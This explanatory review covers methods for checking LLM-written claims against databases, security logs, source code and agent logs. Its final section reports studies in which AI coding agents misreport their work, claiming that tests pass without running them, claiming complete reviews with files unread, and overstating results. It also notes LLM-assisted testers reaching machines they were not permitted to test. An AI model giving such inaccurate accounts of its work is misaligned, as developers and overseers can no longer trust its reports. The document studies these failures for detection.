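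### Turning a claim into a query

To test a connection between values, a checker can turn the claim into a query. An LLM translates the claim into SQL, the standard language for searching databases, or into another programming language. A program runs the code and compares the result with the claim. Suppose that the 14 failed logins came from the address 203.0.113.7. This query counts its successful logins at 02:31:

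```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM logins
WHERE address = '203.0.113.7'
  AND result = 'success'
  AND time = '02:31';
```

The answer is 0, so the log contradicts the claim, provided that it lists every login.

Reports often round their figures, so the comparison usually allows a small tolerance. With a 1 percent tolerance, "14,000 failed logins" matches a count of 14,062, but "15 failed logins" does not match a count of 14. Identifiers such as port numbers need an exact match, because even a slightly different number refers to a different port.

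Reading a table can be more accurate than querying it. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) compared the two on tables small enough to fit in a prompt. On SciTab, a set of claims about tables in scientific papers, Qwen3-32B was right 66.4 percent of the time when it reasoned through the table in words, 61.5 percent with SQL and 58.0 percent with Python. On Wikipedia tables, the three methods were within 2 percentage points of one another. Tuning the instructions put Python slightly ahead on SciTab.

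#### ClaimDB

A model can't check a claim against a large database by reading all of it. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 80 real databases, with an average of 11 tables and 4.6 million records behind each claim. Written out as text, this data would be about 110 million tokens, far more than a model can take in at once.

The researchers began with an existing collection of questions and expert-written SQL queries. They kept the questions whose answers combine a lot of data, for example by averaging, sorting or joining at least three tables. After running the queries, they had GPT-5 write claims that the answer supports, claims that it contradicts, and claims that the database cannot settle. For a question about school enrollment in California, one claim of the last kind was that most families in a certain town choose homeschooling, which the database doesn't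 cover. Three LLMs from other companies reviewed the claims, and the researchers removed any claim that at least one of them objected to. This left 53,368 claims.

The researchers tested 30 models on about 1,000 claims, divided equally among the three kinds. Each model could run up to 20 SQL queries per claim. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Supported claims labeled correctly (%) | Contradicted claims labeled correctly (%) | Absent claims labeled correctly (%) |
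|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.7 | 75.4 | 95.2 | 77.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1 | 79.9 | 93.4 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0 | 66.9 | 68.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1 | 30.6 | 31.1 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.4 | 22.2 | 7.9 | 72.6 |

More than half of the 30 models scored below 55 percent. Without access to the database, GPT-5 mini scored 36.7 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, so its score with access could not have come from memory. All of these models are small or inexpensive, and the strongest current ones would probably do better.

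Weaker models often answered "not enough info" when the database did contain the answer. The leading models seldom made this mistake, but when they got a supported claim wrong, they nearly always called it contradicted. The published figures imply that GPT-5 mini did this for between a fifth and a quarter of the supported claims, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for about a fifth.

#### When the query is wrong

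Most of these errors seem to have come from queries that ran successfully but looked up the wrong thing. Of the queries GPT-5 mini wrote, 93 percent ran successfully, as did 99 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's, and failed queries were no more common among wrong verdicts than among right ones. Theologitis and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked about the oldest mayor of Seattle and wrote a query about Portland. Such a query runs normally and returns a definite number, so the user sees no sign of the mistake in the output.

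One safeguard is to have several models write the query. *MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, 2026) does this to score reports that models write from business tables. An LLM turns each numerical claim into a question, and three other models each write and run their own SQL to answer it. The claim counts as verified if at least two of the three agree within 1 percent. Like votes among LLM judges, this method is less likely to catch mistakes that the models share, such as misreading a column with a misleading name.

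Lin and Tang also examined 200 reports by hand and found invented or wrong numbers in 38.5 percent of them. Many of the wrong values looked plausible but were off by a factor of ten or came from a different column. Checking against a list of allowed numbers, as in VERITYGATE, would miss a value copied from the wrong column, while a correct query would catch it.

A query can also be correct by one definition and wrong by another. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) describes a business reporting system that stores a query with each figure, runs it again before publication and withholds any figure that it can't reproduce. The paper says this protects "arithmetic faithfulness, not definitional correctness". In the login example, one query might count only wrong passwords as failed logins, while another also counts attempts with unknown usernames. Each query would reproduce its own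 result when run again, so someone has to decide which definition the report uses.

### Linking statements to calculations

All of these methods have to reconstruct a calculation after the report is finished. An alternative is to record the connection while the model is working. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, do this for agents that analyze data by writing Python code. The agent builds a graph with three kinds of links:

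- When code runs, the system automatically records which earlier values went into each new value.
- The agent uses a command called "bind" to attach a statement to a value, such as "One address made 14 failed logins" to a variable containing 14.
- It uses "infer" to derive a statement from earlier ones and gives its reason, as in "Someone was probably guessing a password, because one address failed 14 times."

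A reader can trace each statement in the final answer back to the raw data and see whether a suspect conclusion comes from a calculation, a description or an inference. The system accepts "bind" only if the value exists, but it doesn't test whether the description is right, so an agent could wrongly attach "14 successful logins" to the same variable. The error would be easy to locate, but a person or an LLM judge would still have to notice it.

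Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to work this way. To measure grounding, they split each answer into claims and counted how many a judge could recover from the evidence the system exposed. Their model scored 87.6 percent on this measure, compared with 78.5 percent for GPT-5.4 working as an ordinary data agent. Its overall task score was also slightly higher (73.7 compared with 72.0).

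A high grounding rate doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Before the final stage of training, one version of the model was trained on the individual commands but not on complete analyses. Its grounding rate was even higher, at 95.0 percent, but its score on a set of table questions fell from 73.6 to 6.2.

### Security incident reports

A security operations center is a team that monitors an organization's computers for attacks. Its analysts investigate automatic alerts and write reports about them, mostly from logs. LLMs can help with both tasks, but a false statement in a report could lead the team to shut down the wrong machine or ignore a real intrusion.

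The wording of a question can introduce an unsupported claim before the investigation begins. For example, "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" presupposes that there was a port scan. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) rewrote such questions for their test of 25 incidents in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, so that the model first has to say whether there is any evidence of a scan.

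*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a system that can also return an uncertain verdict. An LLM chooses SQL queries for network records and keywords such as "failure" for searching text logs. A second LLM call summarizes the results, and a third labels the alert malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests another round of searching. The system was significantly more accurate than the same LLM asked directly for a verdict. However, the third call receives only the summary, so an unsupported statement in it becomes evidence for the verdict.

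#### DeepFaith

Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, give the report-writing model structured evidence instead of raw logs. Other programs first analyze the activity on the network and choose a response. The LLM then receives four kinds of information:

- the estimated stage of the attack, with a probability
- the most important events, as links between programs, files and network connections
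- the times of the key events
- the chosen response and the reason for it

In one example, an attacker runs a script on one computer to steal passwords and uses them to log in to a database server. The system estimates a 78 percent probability that the attacker is moving between machines and decides to cut the first computer off from the network. The LLM turns this into a summary, a timeline and an explanation of the response. Its instructions are to use more cautious language when the probability is lower.

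The system then splits the security report into claims and uses the FActScore formula to calculate the share that match the evidence. If the share is below 0.8, the LLM writes the report again. The example report scored 0.83 and passed, so about one claim in six could still be unsupported.

Phan and colleagues compared the system with three alternatives in a simulated company network. All the LLM-based methods used Llama 2 13B, an old model.

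| Method | Claims supported (%) | Rate of invented events (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM with a plain prompt | 68 | 21.4 |
| LLM with step-by-step reasoning | 75 | 15.8 |
| Fixed template | 72 | 5.2 |
| DeepFaith | 92 | 6.1 |

The share of events whose time matched the evidence also rose, from 60 percent with the plain prompt to 88 percent. Most of the improvement came before the final check, since 86 percent of claims were supported without it.

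The size of the gain is uncertain. DeepFaith uses the same score to reject reports and to grade them, which favors it. The plain prompt also left out the stage probabilities, so that model had less evidence to work from. A template that copies fields from the evidence should produce almost no unsupported claims, yet it scored only 72 percent, so the scoring may have failed to match some claims that the evidence supports.

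The evidence includes the stage of the attack, which is estimated by a neural network and not recorded in a log. A report can therefore be fully grounded in the evidence and still repeat a wrong estimate.

#### A checklist for reports

Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) asked in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* what experienced analysts look for in a report. They reviewed 13 public guidelines, interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organizations, and arrived at 11 criteria. Two of these are that a report should state its assumptions and that it should link its evidence to its conclusions clearly enough for a third party to follow the reasoning. The practitioners complained about reports that only list log entries, because they also want to know whether the alert is real and why the analyst thinks so.

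The researchers turned these criteria into a checklist. One item requires the report to give evidence for each observation, along with its source and how the analyst obtained it. Another requires an explanation if the report attributes an incident to normal operations. Two people independently applied the checklist to ten real reports and agreed on whether an item was satisfied just over 60 percent of the time. Okada and colleagues also built MESSALA, a system in which an LLM rates reports with the checklist. They found that its ratings reflected the views of experienced analysts better than earlier LLM-based methods did.

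*LEGION* (2026), a test of AI investigators, also requires specific evidence. Its LLM judge credits a finding only if the report includes details such as addresses, times or tool output, and gives no credit for repeating the original alert. But the judge is given only the report and a list of expected findings, not the logs. A checklist has the same limit if the person or LLM using it reads only the report. An invented log entry with a precise time could satisfy either one, so someone still needs to check the details against the logs.

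### Checking the login summary

A program can check most of the login summary by looking up log entries. In the invented log, the 14 failed logins came from 203.0.113.7 and the successful one came from 198.51.100.4.

| Claim | Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One address made 14 failed logins | Count failures for each address | 14 for 203.0.113.7 | Supported |
| A login succeeded at 02:31 | Search for successes at 02:31 | One entry | Supported |
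| The address with the failed logins made the 02:31 login | Compare the two addresses | They differ | Contradicted |
| The server runs OpenSSH 8.9 | Look up the version | 8.9 | Supported |
| OpenSSH 8.9 has a known critical flaw | Search for a field about flaws | No such field | Absent |

The claim about the flaw needs a second source, such as the program's code.

Other statements an analyst might want in the report have no matching field. For example, "Someone was trying to guess a password" is a claim about intent. Queries can collect evidence for it, such as the time between login attempts and whether the usernames differed. Fourteen attempts in ten seconds with 14 usernames would suggest an attack, while one attempt every hour with the same username would look more like a forgotten script. The program can report either pattern exactly, but a person has to judge what it shows about intent.

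Similarly, a query may not establish what caused an event. If both addresses had been the same, a query could have shown that the successful login followed the failures, but not that the person guessed the password, because the account's owner might have mistyped it 14 times before getting it right. More searching may not help, since some causes leave no trace. *SLS-Bench* (2026), which tests incident summaries using artificial logs, deliberately includes this problem by specifying which system events produce log entries and which do not. In the login case, the analyst could ask the account's owner what happened that night, and the report could cite the answer as a second source.

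## How are reported software vulnerabilities checked against the code?

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do harm, such as reading other people's data. A vulnerability report describes the flaw to the people who maintain the program, and its main source is the program's code. Like an incident report based on logs, it can combine accurate details with a wrong conclusion. A checker can test more of the claims than it could with logs, because it can run the code as well as read it.

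Suppose a report about the login server reads: "The function `read_name` copies the username into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. Anyone on the network can send a longer name and crash the server for all users." A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory. The report contains five claims, and each needs a different check.

| Claim | Check | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| `read_name` exists and copies the username into a 64-byte buffer | Look up the function | The code has no such function |
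| A name sent over the network reaches `read_name` | Trace the data with static analysis | The name always comes from a file that only the administrator can edit |
| Nothing checks the length first | Examine every route to the function with static analysis | An earlier function always rejects long names |
| A long name crashes the program | Run a proof of concept in isolation | An analysis of all possible inputs shows that none can cause a crash |
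| The crash harms other users | Compare the effect with the documentation and security policy | Each user has a separate process, so only the sender loses the connection |

Looking up the reported code takes seconds and exposes reports about code that doesn't exist. Static analysis examines code without running it, for example to trace where a value comes from and which conditions it must meet along the way. A proof of concept is a small program or input that triggers the flaw. Maintainers run it in an isolated environment, such as a container cut off from other systems, so that it can't do damage. They need to run it themselves because an AI agent's claim that its test succeeded also has to be checked.

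The last claim depends on what the program is supposed to allow, so the code alone may not settle it.

### The curl project's experience

curl is an open-source tool and library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, has written a series of blog posts about the effect of AI on the vulnerability reports it receives.

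These posts show why it helps to separate invented reports from invalid ones. An *invented* report describes code or behavior that doesn't exist. An *invalid* report describes a flaw that is not a vulnerability. Every invented report is invalid, but an invalid report can describe the code accurately.

From 2019, curl paid rewards for vulnerability reports, and by mid-2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine problems. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) describes how the quality of reports fell. By early July 2025, about 5 percent of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, down from roughly 15 percent in 2024. About 20 percent were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for worthless AI-generated reports. Three or four people worked on each report, usually spending 30 minutes to three hours each.

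The curl project stopped paying rewards on January 31, 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). It also moved its reports from the platform HackerOne to GitHub, but moved them back on March 1, partly because GitHub offered no way to publish invalid reports (*curl security moves again*, 2026). Stenberg wants the project to publish every report after handling it, including the incorrect ones, so outsiders can check the maintainers' verdicts too.

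By April, the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16 percent, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Nearly every report showed signs of AI use, and reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. More of the unconfirmed reports also identified real bugs. AI use alone therefore can't explain the poor reports of 2025. The end of the rewards may have helped, but maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, which suggests better AI tools were a larger cause.

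#### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities

In May 2026, curl's maintainers received the results of a scan by Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", where "confirmed" meant only that the model was confident in them. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg reports that the security team examined the five findings for several hours and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug.

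The scan also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, but he still called AI tools much better at finding flaws than traditional code analyzers. The scan covered only curl, which is unusually well tested. Earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in it, so fewer easy bugs were left to find.

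A larger set of reports arrived in November from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code. The table compares the maintainers' verdicts, and its figures for the second scan come from Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos scan, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
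| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

Of the OSS Scanner reports, 11 percent described vulnerabilities, but 91 percent described real problems. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities is therefore a poor measure of how well the reports matched the code. That share also depends on the maintainers' standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which they had recently raised for low-severity flaws. The "completely wrong" report described the opposite of the actual situation, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

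Stenberg reports that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. AI tools still often misjudge whether a bug is a vulnerability, as human reporters do. The main problem is now the volume of reports. Since October 26, the project has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, partly so that others can help assess them.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

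A report can correctly identify a function as vulnerable but explain the flaw wrongly. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified a function as vulnerable. The flaw was that a call to `strncpy`, a command that copies text, could read past the end of a block of memory. The model's explanation described this call as "good practice" and blamed a different command further down. A developer who followed the explanation would probably have left the flaw in place.

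To measure how often this happens, they gave ten models 114 known vulnerabilities, with the code from before and after each fix. The models gave a verdict and a root cause, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that named the type of flaw to look for. GPT-5 then compared each root cause with a reference explanation that experts had verified. GPT-5 was about 95 percent accurate on a sample of 400 answers that people also judged.

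Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3 percent) came with a wrong explanation. The share was 34.6 percent with the plain prompt and 26.1 percent when the prompt named the type of flaw.

However, the same counts imply that only 52.5 percent of all 4,560 verdicts were correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Many of the correct verdicts may have been lucky guesses, which are unlikely to come with the right explanation. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, so the 30.3 percent figure may not apply to newer models that detect flaws more reliably.

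Another test suggests that even correct explanations often depended on superficial features of the code. The researchers took 100 small test programs and changed details that don't affect the flaw, for example by renaming variables or adding code that never runs. They scored the models with a version of F1 in which a detected flaw counts only if the model also explains it correctly. With the plain prompt, the changes lowered the average score from 53 to 27 percent.

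Lu and colleagues sorted the wrong explanations into 12 types of error. Most misread what the code does or drew faulty inferences, such as by ignoring a check that makes the code safe. Fewer referred to variables or functions that don't exist. Checking only whether the code mentioned exists would therefore miss most of these errors.

#### An audit of free-form explanations

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) examined newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It used 64 functions with a "use-after-free" flaw, in which a program uses memory it has already released, and the repaired version of each. Two security experts read the explanations that four models wrote without a required format.

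Between 19 and 34 percent of the answers, depending on the model, relied on claims that could not be verified from the supplied code, such as what another function does. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside facts, such as known vulnerabilities, in 44 percent of its answers, and 61 percent of those facts were wrong. According to the paper's abstract, about 60 percent of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. That figure isn't in the paper's table of results, so the more specific figures above are safer to use.

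One of their examples shows how a misleading code comment can cause such an error. A program calls `cache_remove`, and a comment beside the call suggests that this removes an entry from memory, but the function only removes the entry from an index. The real flaw is that the program releases the memory a few lines later and then uses it again. The model relied on the comment and flagged a harmless line between the call and the release, but still reached the correct verdict of "use-after-free". The same comment misled an LLM judge that reviewed the explanation.

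### Explanations that a program can check

Both groups propose replacing free-form explanations with structured ones. Lu and colleagues' system, DAGVUL, has a model write its reasoning as a graph. The starting points may contain only facts from the code, such as the size of a buffer. Each later step must name the earlier steps it depends on, and every chain must end in a conclusion that the code is vulnerable or safe. A reader can then trace that conclusion back to particular lines of code.

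They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write these graphs, with rewards for complete chains and correct final verdicts. When the prompt named the type of flaw, the model scored 78.9 percent on the stricter F1 measure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.1 percent. Neither reward directly tests whether each step is true, so a well-formed graph could still contain a false statement about the code.

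VERA, a system by Hu, Ahir and colleagues, checks more of the individual statements. The model fills in a four-part form, shown here for the `cache_remove` example, where the variable `e` points to the entry.

| Part of the form | Model's entry | Comparison with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and memory operations | `cache_remove` releases `e` | Leaves out the real releases and the later use |
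| Changes of state | `e` goes from "allocated" to "freed" at `cache_remove` | `cache_remove` releases nothing |
| Type of flaw | Use-after-free | Right type, but at the wrong line |
| Verdict | Vulnerable | Correct |

VERA then runs eight checks on the form. Six rely mainly on fixed rules. They test, for example, whether every variable exists in the code, whether each change of state matches a real operation, and whether the verdict agrees with the steps before it. An LLM performs the other two, which look for unsupported assumptions and for cases where two names refer to the same memory.

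The researchers tested the checks by inserting known errors into completed forms. The rules caught every wrong change of state and every contradictory verdict, but only 53 to 71 percent of errors in the lists of variables, operations and steps. Unsupported assumptions, such as trusting an outdated comment, were harder to catch. When GPT-4.1 checked for them, it caught 20 to 47 percent, depending on the type of flaw. In the `cache_remove` example, two of the rule-based checks also catch the mistake.

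In a larger test with six models, VERA found errors about as often in explanations of correct verdicts as in explanations of wrong ones. Hu, Ahir and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. But an error flagged by VERA is also little help in judging whether the verdict is right, and some of these errors may be harmless omissions from a long form.

An LLM judge reportedly found no error in 87 percent of the cases that VERA faulted. This is the judge's miss rate only if VERA was right each time. The two also checked different texts, since the judge read free-form explanations and VERA read the completed forms.

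### When the analysis tool is wrong

Many systems give an LLM the results of static analysis to help it judge a piece of code. These results can include a *false alarm*, which reports that a safeguard is missing when it is present, or a *false assurance*, which reports a safeguard that doesn't exist. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether models notice such errors.

In one study, researchers built a simple analyzer that writes notes about risky operations in a function, then altered some of the notes. One false assurance was that line 12 checks a number before the program uses it, although line 12 contains only the command `return -1;`. The model had the numbered code in its prompt, so it could have refuted the note by reading that line. The study used 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, 11 versions of models from four companies, and 16,572 audits in total.

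The model deepseek-chat detected 75 percent of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but 64 percent when the notes falsely said those operations were safe. False assurances also lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of seven other models. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67 to 79 percent, apparently because the model looked for the safeguard that was reported missing and found it.

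A model that calls almost everything vulnerable has little room to be influenced by a false alarm, so Liu and Gao also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts in its own direction:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The assurance shift uses vulnerable functions and the alarm shift uses repaired ones. A positive asymmetry means models follow false assurances more than false alarms. In a preplanned test of seven models, the average asymmetry was 0.16 (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24).

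Changing the instructions did not reliably solve the problem. A more promising method was to check each note against the code in a separate request, then show the model which notes were false. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

The researchers wrote the false notes themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real tools give false assurances. True notes barely improved accuracy, so an operator who supplies such notes may gain little from them and may miss vulnerabilities when a note is false.

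### Running a proof of concept

Running the code avoids some of these problems because the result doesn't depend on how a model reads it. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to check reports about software for training AI models and running AI agents. Its system, InfraScope, starts with a known vulnerability and searches other projects for similar ones.

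An agent first checks each suspected flaw by reading the code, and chooses one of four conclusions:

- *Exploitable*: the code supports a realistic attack.
- *Conditionally exploitable*: an attack works only with certain inputs.
- *Library risk*: the project uses a risky library but doesn't expose the flaw.
- *Non-exploitable*: for example, an attacker can't reach the code or a safeguard blocks the attack.

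If the flaw seems exploitable and the software can be set up safely, the agent writes a minimal proof of concept and runs it in an isolated container. It tries again if the test fails for a technical reason such as a missing software package.

In a test on 20 projects, InfraScope reported 31 flaws, and the researchers judged 24 of them to be real. Claude Code, a general coding agent, found 25 real flaws but also reported 39 false ones. The study doesn't isolate the effect of running the code, so InfraScope's narrower search may account for part of this difference. Both tools missed most of the 69 real flaws that the compared tools found together.

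In most of InfraScope's seven false reports, the suspicious code did run, but running it gave nobody any power they didn't already have. One report concerned a notebook tool whose purpose is to execute whatever code its user enters. The proof of concept correctly showed that the code would run, but the claim of harm was wrong. Curl's maintainers faced a similar question with the three documented shortcomings in the Mythos scan.

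#### Validating findings from penetration tests

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 of them eight hours to test identical copies of a network. Only half the testers could use an LLM agent.

The researchers split the testers' reports into separate findings and merged those that named the same target, weak point and result. They then checked each finding against evidence of what had happened during the test, and accepted it only if the tester had demonstrated a distinct security result. For example, if a tester already had access to a database, exporting more data from it did not count as another finding. This left 128 distinct findings.

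Testers with an LLM produced more valid findings and reached more machines, but they also tested more machines they were not permitted to test. LLMs helped some testers verify and correct results, although reports written by LLMs could still be inaccurate or incomplete. More findings also meant more evidence to review. In a separate survey of 167 people with testing experience, 85 percent thought human involvement would be necessary even if LLMs were technically able to work alone.

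### Showing that a report is false

A working proof of concept shows that the program can fail in the way described. The report may still be right if the proof of concept doesn't work, because the test may contain a mistake, use the wrong settings, or miss the one input that triggers the flaw. In the `read_name` example, a 100-character name might cause a real overflow with no visible effect, because it overwrites memory that the server isn't using at that moment.

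*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains the underlying difference. An *execution* is one run of the program with particular inputs and conditions.

report is true: at least one possible execution reaches the error

report is false: no possible execution reaches the error

Dismissing a vulnerability report requires showing that no execution of the program triggers the bug, and a failed proof of concept shows this for only one execution. Some static analyzers can cover all executions by considering every possible value at once, but this is usually impractical for a program as large as the Linux kernel.

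In Li and colleagues' system, EVIDENT, an LLM writes a small program, called a harness, that sets up only the relevant part of the code. A static analyzer, rather than the LLM, then checks whether any execution of the harness can reach the error.

The harness can hide a flaw. In one real case, the code rejected numbers above 16 before using them to control how much it wrote to memory, but certain negative numbers passed this check and became large positive ones when the program copied them into a smaller variable. An LLM might reasonably assume that the input is between 0 and 16 and write that assumption into the harness. The analyzer would then miss the error.

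EVIDENT therefore checks three things before it accepts a harness:

1. Numerical inputs can take every value that their data type allows.
2. The harness reaches the operation where the error should occur.
3. It doesn't skip earlier steps on the reported path to that operation.

If the harness passes and the analyzer rules out the error, EVIDENT dismisses the warning. In every other case, including when the analysis runs out of time, the warning stays open.

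The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, made up of 40 real bugs and 160 false alarms. Depending on the LLM, it dismissed 49 to 64 percent of the false alarms and none of the real bugs. Other systems in which GPT-5.5 made the final decision dismissed 11 to 18 of the real bugs. Their overall accuracy was still 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points higher than EVIDENT's, because they also dismissed more of the false alarms, which outnumbered the real bugs four to one. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a system for dismissing security warnings.

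EVIDENT could still miss real bugs, because its three checks catch common mistakes in a harness but don't prove that it preserves every dangerous execution. It missed none of the 40 real bugs in the test, but a sample that small is also consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 7 percent. A single analysis tool reported 39 of the 40, so other kinds of warning might give different results. Even with GPT-5.5, its best model, EVIDENT left 98 of the 200 warnings for people to review, and 58 of those were false alarms.

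## How are AI agents' reports of their own work checked?

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and edits software. When it finishes a task, it usually writes a short report on what it did, and the developer may read little else. The sources for this report are the files as the agent left them and a log of each command it ran, with the output. The software that runs the agent creates the log automatically, so a checker can compare the report with a record the agent did not write.

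### Matching a claim to the log

Suppose an agent fixes `read_name`, a login server function that copied usernames without checking their length, and reports "All tests pass." A checker looks for the command that ran the tests, reads its output, and confirms that the agent did not change the code afterwards.

| Failure | Example from the log |
|---|---|
| The action never happened | No command runs any tests |
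| The action happened but failed | The tests ran, and 2 of 40 failed |
| The action shows less than the report claims | All 40 tests passed, but the agent then edited `read_name` again |

All three occur in real work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a session in which an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them.

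*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the other two failures. In one, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The code ran but discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, so the user saw the same errors as before. In another, an agent tested a plug-in with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally. The plug-in hung as soon as the user tried it in the real program. The report would have been accurate if the agent had described the simulated test and added that the real startup "remains to be checked".

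The last kind of failure seems to be the most common, and it is the hardest to detect because the reported action is real and often succeeded. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3 percent, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. Only 13 misreported whether or when an action occurred, or what it changed. A checker that only confirms that reported commands appear in the log would therefore miss most of these errors. The shares could differ among errors that users never noticed.

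### How often are reports unsupported?

Two other studies tested agents on set tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested them on reviewing collections of files, and *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) on building or improving other AI agents. The rates in the four studies differ widely, partly because each counts something different.

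| Study | What counts as unsupported | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues, narrow measure | The report claims a complete review, but the agent left a file unread | 52.8% of incomplete reviews |
| Smyth and colleagues, broad measure | As above, or the report doesn't mention the gap | 80.4% of incomplete reviews |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one claim contradicts the records or goes beyond them | 37.2% of 435 reports |
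| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | No logged action supports the claim, according to rules and an LLM judge | 35.3% of claims |
| Wang and colleagues | The report claims a completion that the agent's own records contradict | 6 of 42 reports on new agents, 3 of 19 on improved ones |

#### Claims of a complete review

Smyth and colleagues tested 12 models on five tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a review of mathematical proofs. Each task came with a collection of files small enough for the model to take in at once. A program counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. An LLM judge then compared each report with the list of unread files. The table shows results for six of the models.

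| Model | Reviews that covered every file (%) | Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete (%) | Incomplete reviews that left the gap unmentioned (%) | Misleading in either way (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 59.0 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 51.7 | 13.3 | 65.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 73.6 | 1.9 | 75.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 9.8 | 65.9 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 55.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |
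| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 57.6 | 37.3 | 94.9 |

The ranking of the models depends on what counts as misleading. Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims of a complete review, but it usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 was the least misleading of the 12 models when both false claims and omissions count.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more (76.8 percent), but their users at least knew it was unfinished.

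In a separate experiment with six models, telling agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents led them to cover more files but did not make their reports more honest. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83 to 100 percent were misleading, depending on the model.

These rates apply to demanding reviews. The researchers chose large collections with connected files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

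#### Reports from real projects

Two studies, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, use SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports with the records that preceded them. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not establish it, so a missing test alone did not count. They found unfaithful claims in 162 reports, 100 of which had more than one.

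Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how much agents leave out of their reports. The 5,851 sessions had a median of 59 actions, while the reports had a median of four claims and referred to 9.4 percent of the actions on average. Much of this is ordinary summarizing, which doesn't make a report ungrounded. However, when agents departed from their original plans, their reports still tended to follow the plans. The further an agent departed, the more closely the order of actions in its report resembled the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55). A checker should therefore not treat a plan as evidence of what happened.

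#### Reports on agents built by agents

The rates in *AgentSWE* are lower because Wang and colleagues count only claims of completion that the records contradict. AI agents labeled these cases, and the researchers reviewed the labels. The records contradicted nine reports that said the work was complete and none that admitted partial failure.

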